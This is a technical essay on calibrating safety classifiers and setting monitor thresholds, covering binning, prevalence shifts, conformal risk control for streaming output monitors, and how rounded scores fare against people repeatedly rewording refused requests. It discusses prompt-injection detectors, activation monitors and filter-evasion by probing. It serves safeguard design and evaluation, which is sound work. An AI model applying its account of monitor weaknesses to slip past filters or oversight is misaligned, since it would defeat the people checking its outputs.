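Bins can also correct a score. Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, turns a fine score into a coarse one whose values are measured probabilities. The operator labels a random sample of messages and sorts them by the guard's score, then divides the sorted list into groups of equal size and calculates the share of harmful messages in each. For each new message, the operator finds the group whose score range includes the message and reports that group's share as the probability of harm.

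The groups could instead cover equal ranges of the score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) points out that some of these groups may contain very few labelled cases. This is especially likely with guards, because many of them give scores close to 0 or 1.

The method also needs a minimum group size. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, keeps at least ten labelled cases in each group. Ten cases may be enough to tell a rate of 20% from one of 80%. But if 2% of messages are harmful, a group of ten has an 82% chance of containing none.

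### 5,000 labels and 100 harmful messages

Suppose an operator labels 5,000 random messages and 2% of them, or 100, are harmful. If it divides them into ten groups of 500, and a group's true rate is 2%, the standard error of the measured rate is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

With a hundred groups of 50, the standard error is 2 percentage points, as large as the rate. A group with a true rate of 2% has a 36% chance of containing no harmful messages, in which case the operator would report a probability of zero.

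In practice, most of the harmful messages will fall in the top groups, because the guard gives them high scores. Suppose the guard's fine scores are distributed like the invented filter's, with a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. The top group of the ten then contains about 74 of the 100 harmful messages, so about 15% of the messages in that group are harmful, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The bottom five groups together contain only two or three harmful messages.

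Equal-sized groups are therefore a poor use of these labels. Half of the labels confirm that low-scoring messages are almost never harmful, while the top group combines messages near its lower edge, about 4% of which are harmful, with the top 50, about 55% of which are harmful. An operator that can choose which messages to label can take equal numbers from several score ranges, with narrower ranges near the top. It must choose at random within each range, and it needs to know how much traffic each range contains to calculate an overall rate.

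The number of groups involves a trade-off between two errors. Merging messages with different probabilities worsens the Brier score, as it did for the rounded forecasts, and estimating each group's rate from fewer labels worsens it too. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and B groups share n labels, the total increase is about:

1/(12B²) + B/(6n)

This is smallest when B is the cube root of n, which gives 10 groups for 1,000 labels, 17 for 5,000 and 27 for 20,000. The formula doesn't apply directly to rare harm, but it shows that the useful number of groups grows slowly, since an operator needs eight times as many labels to justify twice as many groups.

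### Fitting a curve before grouping

Kumar and colleagues need fewer labels because they combine binning with a fitted curve. They divide the labelled data into three parts. They use the first to fit a simple curve that converts the raw score into a probability, and the second to set the bin boundaries so that each bin contains the same number of cases. They use the third to average the curve's values in each bin. The model then outputs the average for whichever bin a case falls into.

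Histogram binning averages the labels in each bin, which are all 0 or 1. The curve's values within a bin are usually close together, so their average is much less affected by chance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are the numbers of labels needed to reach a calibration error of ε with B bins:

| Method | Labels needed | With B = 100 and ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve alone | 1/ε² | 2,500 |
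| Histogram binning | B/ε² | 250,000 |
| Curve, then bins | 1/ε² + B | 2,600 |

The last column is useful only for comparing the methods, because the constants could change the actual numbers a lot. In an experiment on small photographs with 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class, fitting a curve first reduced calibration error by 35% compared with histogram binning, which is far less than you might expect from the table.

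For the invented filter with 5,000 labels, a fitted logistic curve helps most where harmful messages are rarest. In a group of 50 messages from the middle of the traffic, where about 0.3% of messages are harmful, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points when counting labels and about 0.07 when using the curve. In the top group of 50, the curve reduces the standard error only from 7 points to about 5.

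These gains assume that the curve has the right shape, which is true by design for the invented filter. The guarantee from Kumar and colleagues has the same weakness, since it ensures only that the result will be almost as good as the best curve of the chosen type. But unlike a curve alone, the binned version has a finite number of outputs, so the operator can measure its error with new labels.

### Guarantees without a curve

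Gupta and Ramdas prove a guarantee for histogram binning that makes no assumption about the guard or the shape of the curve. The labelled messages only need to be a random sample of the traffic. With probability 1 − α, every group's reported rate is within ε of its true rate, where:

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so ⌊n/B⌋ is roughly the number of labels in each group. For a 90% guarantee, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 groups for 1,000 labels (with errors of up to 0.12), 10 for 5,000 (up to 0.08) and 22 for 20,000 (up to 0.06).

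An earlier guarantee required the operator to set the group boundaries with one part of the data and count harmful cases in another. With ten groups and an allowed error of 0.1, it required about 17,500 labels to cover a typical case. The new proof lets the operator use the same data for both steps and requires about 1,500 labels for a typical case, or 2,900 to cover all ten groups at once. On a set of credit records, 500 labels were enough in practice.

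Even the improved guarantee is too loose for rare harm. With 5,000 labels and ten groups, ε is 7.3 percentage points, so a group with a reported rate of 2% could have a true rate from 0% to 9%. Reducing ε to one point would take about 265,000 labels. ε is this large because the formula allows for rates near 50%, where chance has the largest effect. For a single group, a standard interval for proportions is narrower. If 10 of 500 messages are harmful, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 3.7%.

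Levels also have a mathematical advantage here. Gupta and Ramdas cite a proof that any recalibration method with a useful guarantee of this kind must output a countable set of values rather than a continuous range. A continuous score can be well calibrated, but an operator can't guarantee that it is without assumptions about the curve.

### What a level means when prevalence changes

All these methods measure the rate of harm in one particular mix of messages. The rate in each level changes with prevalence, the share of all messages that are harmful. In the invented four-level filter, 30.9% of harmful messages and 0.62% of harmless ones are rated HIGH. The ratio of these two shares, called the likelihood ratio, is about 50. To find the odds that a HIGH message is harmful, the operator multiplies the overall odds of harm by this ratio:

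odds of harm in a level = likelihood ratio × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

At 1% prevalence, the odds are 50/99, which is a probability of about 33%. The table shows what each level means at three prevalences.

| Level | Likelihood ratio | 50% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 50 | 98% | 33% | 5% |
| MEDIUM | 6.3 | 86% | 6% | 0.6% |
| LOW | 1.0 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
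| NEGLIGIBLE | 0.10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A provider that calibrated this filter on a balanced test set could truthfully report that 98% of HIGH messages were harmful, but a customer with 0.1% prevalence would find that 95% of HIGH messages were harmless. Fine-grained scores have the same problem, and temperature scaling doesn't solve it, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Fitting one temperature on held-out data, as Hu suggests, gives operators calibrated thresholds only if the data have about the same prevalence as the live traffic.

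An operator that knows both prevalences can correct either kind of score by adjusting the odds. For a fine score, this means adding the same constant to every log-odds value, which leaves the ranking unchanged. LLaDA-Guard suits this correction because its raw score estimates the log of the likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues convert that score to a probability by assuming that harmful and safe texts are equally common, but an operator could use its own prevalence instead.

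The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages each still score as they did before, which new attacks can make untrue. The likelihood ratio for the top level is also hard to measure, because few harmless messages reach it. A balanced test like Hu's has about 700 harmless items, and only four or so would be rated HIGH. Chance could easily make that two or seven, which would change the estimated ratio severalfold.

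Calibration can look much better or worse than it is when a test set has an unusual proportion of harmful inputs. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026, *From Detection to Decision*) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack an AI application. Attacks made up 88% of their test set. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average probability of 0.01, so its ECE was 0.82. If only 1% of the inputs had been attacks, its ECE would probably have been about 0.1 or less, because a score near 0 would usually have been right. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their calibration results to live systems.

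Two of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used contain only harmful prompts. A guard that gave every prompt in these sets a probability of 1 of being unsafe would have an ECE of zero. This affects their results for contextual calibration, which divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives for an empty input. WildGuard assigns a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two harmful-only sets, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation.

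Liu and colleagues conclude that the method works well for prompts. For Llama Guard 2, it lowered the average ECE from 22.9% to 20.0%, but without the two harmful-only sets, it raised the average from 20.7% to 22.0%.

Prevalence also affects which model an operator should use. Hu calculates a weighted error for each model's yes-or-no verdicts from its false alarms and misses. When 1% of messages are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the six general-purpose models, at 0.15 per message, but flagging nothing would give only 0.10. OLMo also has nearly the lowest ECE of the six, yet it misses 54% of harmful items.

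### Ranking with the fine score, checking with groups

An operator can group scores to check calibration and still store the fine score for every message. It can use the fine scores to set thresholds and order the review queue, and keep a separate table of the measured rate of harm in each score range.

In the example with 2% harmful messages, suppose reviewers can read 1% of the traffic, or 50 of every 5,000 messages. With the fine score, they read the top 50 and find about 27 harmful ones. With only the ten groups, they would have to pick 50 at random from the top group of 500 and would find about seven. The group's rate of 15% is well calibrated in both cases.

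The table describes only the average message in each group. If a threshold falls in the middle of a group, the messages just above it may be much less harmful than the group's rate implies. The operator should therefore put a group boundary at the threshold and label extra messages close to it. (Guarantees for a single threshold are a separate problem, and don't require a calibrated probability for every message.)

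A customer who receives only groups can't do this. Recalibration doesn't help because, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes, it adds no decision boundaries to a score with a handful of values. Scores that cluster at the extremes cause similar trouble. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that gives only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting one temperature reduced it to 1.5%. A guard that reasons first put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. An operator could measure the rate of harm at each of those two values, but when false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

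Ranking messages by score and checking calibration differ most when labels are very scarce. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that 150 labels are enough to estimate one overall rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. They consider a single group reasonable in that case, although it gives every message the same probability. An operator with 150 labels can still send the highest-scoring messages to reviewers first, and their decisions will add labels in the high-score range, where the operator needs them most.

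## Choosing a monitor's threshold from limited data

Many operators need only one threshold, with some assurance that it will flag no more than, say, 5% of harmless cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets such a threshold for a monitor that checks a language model's output while the model is still writing.

A separate model, called the verifier, reads the output after each step and estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. A step can be a single token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below the threshold, and the system can then stop the model or call a reviewer. The risk score is one minus the probability, so the monitor flags an output if its highest risk score exceeds one minus the threshold.

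### Risk control step by step

The operator collects outputs that people or a stronger model have labelled safe, and records the highest risk score each one reached. The operator then chooses which error to limit, in this case the share of safe outputs that set off an alarm, and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps this share within the limit.

An operator with 200 safe outputs and a 5% limit on the false alarm rate could use the lowest threshold that flags at most 10 of them. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, whose scores had the same two distributions as those of the invented four-level filter. About half of the thresholds, one per dataset, had a true false alarm rate above 5%.

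Risk control adds a safety margin. Schirmer and colleagues use two versions, which differ in what they guarantee:

| Rule | Safe outputs it may flag, out of 200 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of at most 5% | 10 | None |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | True rate is at most 5% on average |
| Upper confidence bound | 4 | True rate is at most 5% in 95% of samples |

Conformal risk control comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. If a threshold flags k of n safe outputs, the rule accepts it when:

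(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 stands for the next safe output. If that output comes from the same source as the other 200, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all 201 are sorted by risk. The rule allows at most 10 of the 201 to set off an alarm, so the next output's chance of setting one off is at most 10/201, or just under 5%.

This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With 200 outputs, about 45% of samples would lead to a threshold with a true rate above 5%, usually by a percentage point or two.

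The second version is stricter. For each threshold, the operator calculates the highest false alarm rate still plausible given the sample, and accepts the threshold only if this upper bound is within the limit. The 4 in the table comes from the exact binomial distribution, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no errors in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, which would allow only 3.

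Both guarantees hold however bad the verifier is, because they limit only false alarms. They assume that future safe outputs resemble the labelled ones. New attacks don't break this assumption, since they change only the unsafe outputs, but a new group of harmless users might. An operator can also limit missed detections by applying the same method to labelled unsafe outputs, but new attacks would break that guarantee.

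### The simple monitor against its rival

Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores. After each step, e-valuator estimates how much more likely that history would be for an unsafe output than for a safe one, and raises an alarm when the ratio is large enough. E-valuator requires training a separate classifier for every step.

The first test used solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" means wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The other two tests used harmful content from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which contain conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, and from FineHarm, which contains single exchanges. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the study, gives approximate results for conformal risk control with a 20% limit on false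 alarms. The last two columns show how much of the output the model had produced, on average, when a correct alarm came.

| Test | Detected, simple monitor | Detected, e-valuator | Point of alarm, simple monitor | Point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
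| Red teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On mathematics, the simple monitor detected about as many errors as e-valuator, and sooner. The red-teaming result is harder to interpret, because each average covers only the conversations that the monitor caught. E-valuator might have caught the same 32% just as early and the other 22% near the end, which would also give an average of 55%.

The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. FineHarm's verifier had been trained specifically for its task, but the Llama Guard verifier used in the red-teaming test had not. On Mistral's mathematics, the researchers also replaced the verifier with a signal that Mistral already produces, the probability it assigned to its least likely token in each step. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

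### What ties do to the guarantee

Both guarantees still hold with ties, but the error rate can be well below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without ties, the average false alarm rate under their rule is within 2/(n + 1) of the limit. With 1,000 safe examples and a limit of 7%, that means between 6.8% and 7%. With ties there is no such lower bound, because if a threshold flags slightly too many cases, it has to be moved to the next score level, which may flag far fewer.

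The four-level filter shows how much this can reduce detection when data are limited. Flagging MEDIUM and above has a true false alarm rate of 6.7%, so an operator with a 7% limit who knew this rate could use that threshold and detect 69% of harmful messages. But the operator has only a sample of 1,000 harmless messages. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the operator can accept only a threshold that flags at most 56 of them. Flagging MEDIUM and above flags 67 on average, and more than 56 in about nine samples out of ten. In those samples, the operator must flag only HIGH, which has a false alarm rate of 0.6% and detects 31% of harmful messages.

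With the fine score, the operator raises the threshold just enough to flag 56 messages. The true false alarm rate then averages 5.7%, and the filter detects about 66% of harmful messages. Both operators need the same safety margin, but it lowers detection by about 4 points with the fine score and usually by 38 points with levels. Conformal risk control has a smaller margin and would accept MEDIUM in nearly two out of three samples.

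Systems that ask a language model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as a score have also been found to leave some of their permitted error unused. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible answers and aims to include an acceptable one 90% of the time. On school mathematics problems it did so 95.6% of the time, so it used less than half of its permitted error and returned larger sets than necessary. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which asks 16 times and so has 17 possible scores, also reports error rates below the limit. *API Is Enough* (2024) adds two finer measures of uncertainty to the share of matching answers because ties made calibration ineffective. Flagging a random part of the tied level would also use up the remaining error, but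 it has the drawbacks of random moderation.

An operator who handles ties carelessly can lose the guarantee. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score among harmless examples, expecting to flag about five of them. If 60 of them share that score and the system flags everything at or above it, at least 60 will be flagged. Gao (2026) avoids this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* by flagging only scores strictly above the threshold, so ties can make the monitor flag too few examples but never too many.

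### Do few levels prevent overfitting?

One argument for levels is that they leave an operator fewer thresholds to try. An operator who tries 1,000 thresholds on the same sample will probably find one that looks good by luck, which is less likely with only three levels.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the observed and the true false alarm rate at one threshold, fixed in advance. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most:

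√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

For 1,000 harmless examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is 4.3 percentage points. If the operator treated 1,000 thresholds as separate tests, the 2 in the formula would become 2,000 and the gap would grow to 7.3 points.

But thresholds of 0.70 and 0.71 flag nearly the same messages, so a sample that is misleading about one is misleading about the other in almost the same way. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart proved in 1990, covers every possible threshold at once. Its formula is identical to Hoeffding's, so by this measure the gap is still 4.3 points whether the score has four values or four billion.

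The comparison makes the fine score look slightly better than it should, because Hoeffding's formula is loose for a single threshold far from the middle. If the true false alarm rate is 5%, the observed rate will be within about 1.4 points of it in 95% of samples. A bound that is tighter in the tail and still covers all thresholds needs an extra logarithmic factor, according to *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024).

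An operator using risk control can avoid even that. Bates and colleagues show that a separate bound for each threshold is enough, because the false alarm rate can only fall as the threshold rises. Their method starts with the highest threshold and moves down until one fails the test. To end up below the threshold where the true rate is exactly 5%, the method must first accept that threshold, which requires its confidence bound to be wrong. The chance of this is at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

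This reasoning doesn't apply to measures that can rise and fall as the threshold moves, such as accuracy or F1. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail badly for such measures. An operator who picks the threshold with the highest F1 on a few hundred examples, as FlexGuard's developers did, may do better by comparing only a few candidate thresholds. The operator can do this without making the score itself coarser, for example by trying only 20, 40 and 60 and keeping the full score for when more data is available.

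### How many harmless examples a low limit needs

A gap of 4.3 points is useless to an operator that can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless messages. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless examples will contain one false alarm on average, and 37% of such samples will contain none. If the true rate is 0.2%, 14% of samples will still contain none. A fine score may offer hundreds of thresholds above the highest-scoring harmless example, but all of them produce zero false alarms on the sample, so the operator can't tell which ones meet the limit.

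The minimum number of examples follows from the same reasoning. If a threshold has a false alarm rate of α, the chance that n harmless examples all score below it is (1 − α)ⁿ. For confidence 1 − δ, this chance must be no more than δ, which gives the requirement in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018):

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless examples for a guarantee on average | Harmless examples for 95% confidence |
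|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With only the minimum number of benign examples, the threshold must be high enough to flag none of them, and it may also miss most harmful messages. At a 0.1% limit and 95% confidence, 10,000 examples allow only four false alarms, so the true rate would average about half the limit. An operator needs the same number of examples to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% whether the threshold is a level such as HIGH or a score such as 0.9731.

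Most traffic is harmless, so it is often feasible to collect a few thousand harmless examples, but their labels have to be very accurate. If three harmful messages among 3,000 are mislabeled as harmless, they will probably score near the top and push the threshold far too high.

The examples must also be independent. Gao tested monitors that score risk from an AI model's internal activations. One test, of AI agents working in a web browser, had many recorded steps but only 23 independent harmless tasks. That is too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Counting each step as a separate example would have hidden this shortage. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a harmless task, each with a 5% probability, the task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each whole output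 as one example.

Even with enough examples, a threshold can exceed its false-alarm limit. In a test of whether agents would obey instructions hidden in a tool's results, Gao set a threshold from 100 harmless cases, with a false-alarm limit of 10%. The main activation monitor then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new cases, or 18.7%. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If they had, a result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the assumption had almost certainly failed.

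### Passing uncertain cases to a second model

Operators can also run a detector that uses little compute on all traffic and send only some cases to a slower, better one. The limit is then on the share of traffic sent to the second stage. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier that reads a language model's activations as the first stage and a larger language model, called the expert, as the second.

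An earlier method waits for a batch of inputs and sends the expert a fixed number whose scores are closest to the median. Pona and colleagues instead train another small classifier to predict how much the expert would improve the verdict. The system calls the expert whenever this prediction exceeds a threshold, so it can decide on each input as it arrives.

The method calibrates the threshold with a form of risk control. In one set of trials, the expert was meant to receive at most 30% of inputs, and the method was allowed to exceed this limit in 10% of trials. It did so in 3% to 9%, depending on the expert and the version of the method. Checking this limit requires no labels, because the operator only counts how many inputs the system passes on. Usable data are therefore much less scarce than for a limit on false alarms.

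The method can also guarantee accuracy, but this requires labels. With a target of 80%, thresholds chosen by their observed accuracy missed the target in 43.6% of trials, compared with 5.6% for the calibrated method. However, the calibrated method sent more than twice as many inputs to the expert, and in a third of trials it could not certify any threshold.

Ties in the middle of the scale make a review budget hard to meet even with unlimited data. Suppose the four-level filter is the first stage, 1% of messages are harmful, and the expert can read 10% of the traffic. The system blocks HIGH and allows NEGLIGIBLE, which leaves MEDIUM (6.4% of messages) and LOW (24.2%) for the expert. Sending only MEDIUM leaves over a third of the expert's capacity unused, and sending both requires about three times the capacity. With a fine score, the operator could widen the band of uncertain scores until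 it held exactly 10% of messages.

Qwen3Guard's middle label has the same drawback. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, the model labeled 23.4% of the safe requests "controversial". A platform that used this label to decide what to review would have to send all of them to the second stage or choose among them in some other way.

The method of Pona and colleagues sends cases to an expert based on the predicted benefit of a second opinion rather than the safety score. Two messages with the same safety level can therefore be treated differently. When the budget allowed the expert to see 35% of inputs, choosing by predicted benefit gave an accuracy 2.8 points higher than choosing by uncertainty. When the expert was weaker than the first stage, the system sent it only about 35% of inputs even if the budget allowed 80%, because sending more would have made the verdicts worse. A platform with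 a coarse safety score could use a fine score of this kind to choose cases for review if it has access to the model's activations and enough past cases judged by both stages.

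## Rounded scores as a defence against repeated probing

The guarantees for a monitor's threshold assume that future harmless cases resemble the labelled ones. They don't cover people who reword a forbidden request after every refusal to get it past the filter. A provider might hope to make this harder by rounding the scores that such people see.

### How much an answer can reveal

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for a yes or no, 2 bits for four levels and just under 10 bits for a number from 0.000 to 1.000.

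Most answers carry less information than these limits, because some values are more common than others. The invented four-level filter labels 69% of harmless messages NEGLIGIBLE and only 0.6% HIGH, so its label for a harmless message carries about 1.2 bits on average. If the filter reveals only whether a message is HIGH, the answer carries about 0.05 bits on average. These averages apply to ordinary traffic, but someone who chooses which messages to send can get closer to the limits.

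An outsider can combine the information from answers about different messages. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as one three-decimal score, so by this count, an outsider who sees only decisions needs about ten times as many queries as one who sees the scores. That is a major obstacle if each account gets 20 attempts a day, but a minor one if a program can send thousands.

The bit count also doesn't measure how useful the information is. The third decimal of a score can carry more than 3 bits about the classifier without helping someone get a message past it.

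### Contestants who fit the noise

Researchers understand this problem best in machine learning contests. Contestants predict the labels of test data. The organiser hides the true labels but shows each submission's error rate on a public leaderboard. Contestants who submit many times can end up fitting their predictions to chance patterns in the hidden sample. The contest site Kaggle therefore uses one part of the test data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking.

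Suppose the hidden labels are coin flips, so that no method can truly do better than 50%. On 4,000 labels, the error rates of random submissions vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A contestant can keep the submissions that scored better than 50% by chance and combine them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, starting with 1,000 random submissions would make the combined submission look 61% accurate, although it would be right only half the time on new data.

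In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran this experiment with error rates rounded to the nearest 0.00001, as on Kaggle, and again with steps of about 0.016. With 4,000 labels, an error rate can take only 4,001 values, so each score carries at most 12 bits even with the finer rounding. The larger steps reduce this to 6 bits, but the combined submission still looked better on the leaderboard than it was. The simulated contestant needed only one bit from each score, which was whether the score was better than 50%, and both kinds of rounding preserved most of that information.

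Counting bits does give a guarantee, but a weak one. If all the answers together carry at most b bits, the contestant could have seen at most 2ᵇ different sets of answers, and so could have arrived at no more than 2ᵇ different final submissions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once limits the gap between the final submission's error on n hidden labels and its true error. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most:

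√( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 4,000 labels and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 2 points if the organiser reveals nothing, 5 points after 23 bits and 30 points after 1,000 bits. Even one bit per submission is therefore too much for a long contest. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) uses this kind of count, called description length, to show when a hidden test set remains valid.

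### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to show a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one. The organiser chooses a step η. If a submission's error is lower than the displayed error by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps showing the old error. With a step of 0.01 and a displayed error of 0.30, a submission with an error of 0.295 leaves the display at 0.30, and one with an error of 0.284 changes it to 0.28.

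With a step of 0.01, the displayed error can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Plain rounding has no such limit, because a score near the edge between two rounded values can move back and forth with every submission. To record everything the Ladder shows over k submissions, it is enough to note which ones changed the display and what it changed to. This takes at most:

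(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits

For a step of 0.1, this comes to 183 bits for 1,000 submissions and 303 bits for a million. If the organiser instead answered yes or no to each submission, the totals could reach 1,000 bits and a million bits.

Blum and Hardt use this count to bound the gap between the displayed error and the true error of the best submission so far. The table shows how the gap grows with the number of submissions k for 4,000 labels, ignoring constants. The last column gives the smallest gap that any method can guarantee.

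| Submissions | Ordinary leaderboard, √(k/n) | Ladder, (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) | Best possible, √(ln k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | No useful limit | 0.18 | 0.06 |

With the constants included, the proof limits the gap to about 22 points for 1,000 submissions, which is too loose to reassure an organiser with 4,000 labels. But the limit rises only slightly, to about 26 points, for a million submissions.

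In the coin-flip experiment, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its step size automatically, requiring each new submission to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between them. They adapted the simulated contestant to exploit the Ladder, but the displayed error stayed within the range expected from chance.

This version displays errors to the nearest 1/n, or 0.00025 in the experiment, so its scores are fine-grained. Blum and Hardt explain that the step size matters more than the precision of the displayed score, because the step controls how often contestants learn something new. The method protects against probing by withholding new scores most of the time.

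Blum and Hardt also recalculated the scores from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder swapped a few places in the top ten, but the differences between those submissions were too small to be statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did little harm to the ranking, though there was also little overfitting for it to prevent.

### What carries over to a safety filter

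The Ladder doesn't transfer well to a live filter, because a user succeeds as soon as a reworded threat gets a low score and passes. A contestant who fits the noise only gets a score that new data would show to be wrong. Blum and Hardt's bound limits errors in an estimate, but not the chance that one harmful message in a thousand passes.

A filter also has to make a new decision to block or deliver each message, and the sender will often find out which it was. The leaderboard needs to show only the best result so far, so it can repeat the old score when a submission isn't an improvement.

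Giving each team its own Ladder assumes that each contestant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest a version that avoids this assumption by using one Ladder for each place in the ranking. Limits on attempts per account have the same weakness on platforms where accounts are free, because one person can open several.

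Limiting how often outsiders learn something new is still useful. An operator can restrict how many refused requests an account may send in a day, or review an account after a run of refusals. Unlike rounding, these measures reduce the number of answers outsiders get.

The Ladder applies much more directly to hidden tests of AI systems, where a developer may adjust a system after each result. *AILuminate* (2025) describes such a test from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The test converts the percentage of a system's responses that violate a safety standard into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A system is Good if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system, so a developer could halve the rate without changing the grade. But the grades don't work like the Ladder, because a system just above that range could change grade after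 a tiny improvement.

MLCommons introduced the grades to help nontechnical users make decisions. For security, it keeps secret which models evaluate the responses and how it combines their results, because a developer with the same evaluation setup could use it to filter a system's responses and get a perfect score without making the system perfectly safe.

The same test also gives a grade for each type of hazard, and such detail can weaken the Ladder's protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study tests with several criteria that users can weight themselves. More submissions can count as the best under some weighting, so the organiser has to reveal more. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm,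 the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

In simulated attacks on four public language model leaderboards, the attacker used systems that randomly sent each question to one of two models. When the leaderboard revealed only new record totals, the attacker's final system came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of any system that no earlier system had matched or beaten on every task, the rate of these false wins was 95%. On one leaderboard, requiring improvements of more than half a percentage point reduced the rate from 56% to 8% for totals, but only from 93% to 67% for task scores. Requiring larger steps also hid genuine improvements.

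These were deliberate attacks, and it is less clear how much ordinary contestants overfit. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that Kaggle's results frequently reveal significant overfitting, but Allouah and Duchi cite a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little sign of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that contestants who act only on clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. People trying to get past a filter have no reason to ignore small improvements.

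### Tests of rounding

Most tests of rounding concern model extraction, in which an outsider trains a copy of a commercial model on its answers. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested rounded probabilities on simple classifiers. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but still far more accurate than copies made from the same number of labels alone. For some decision trees, however, rounding to three or four decimals seriously weakened extraction.

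Removing the probabilities altogether helped more. Making accurate copies from labels alone took about 50 times as many queries for simple two-class models, and about 100 times as many for models with more classes. This would help a company that charges for queries or limits them, but copying was still possible. Rounding had already failed in an older application. *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) addressed recovering face images from rounded scores.

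Neural networks gave similar results. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals lowered the accuracy of copied image classifiers by less than one point on three datasets and did not lower it on the fourth. In a further test on two datasets of handwritten characters, rounding to one decimal weakened the copying and rounding to whole numbers weakened it further, but the copies still reached more than 80% accuracy. Returning only the highest probability reduced the copy's accuracy from 81% to 70% on one set of photographs and had much less effect on the other datasets. The copying took at least 120 million queries, so a limit on queries would probably have hindered it much more than rounding did.

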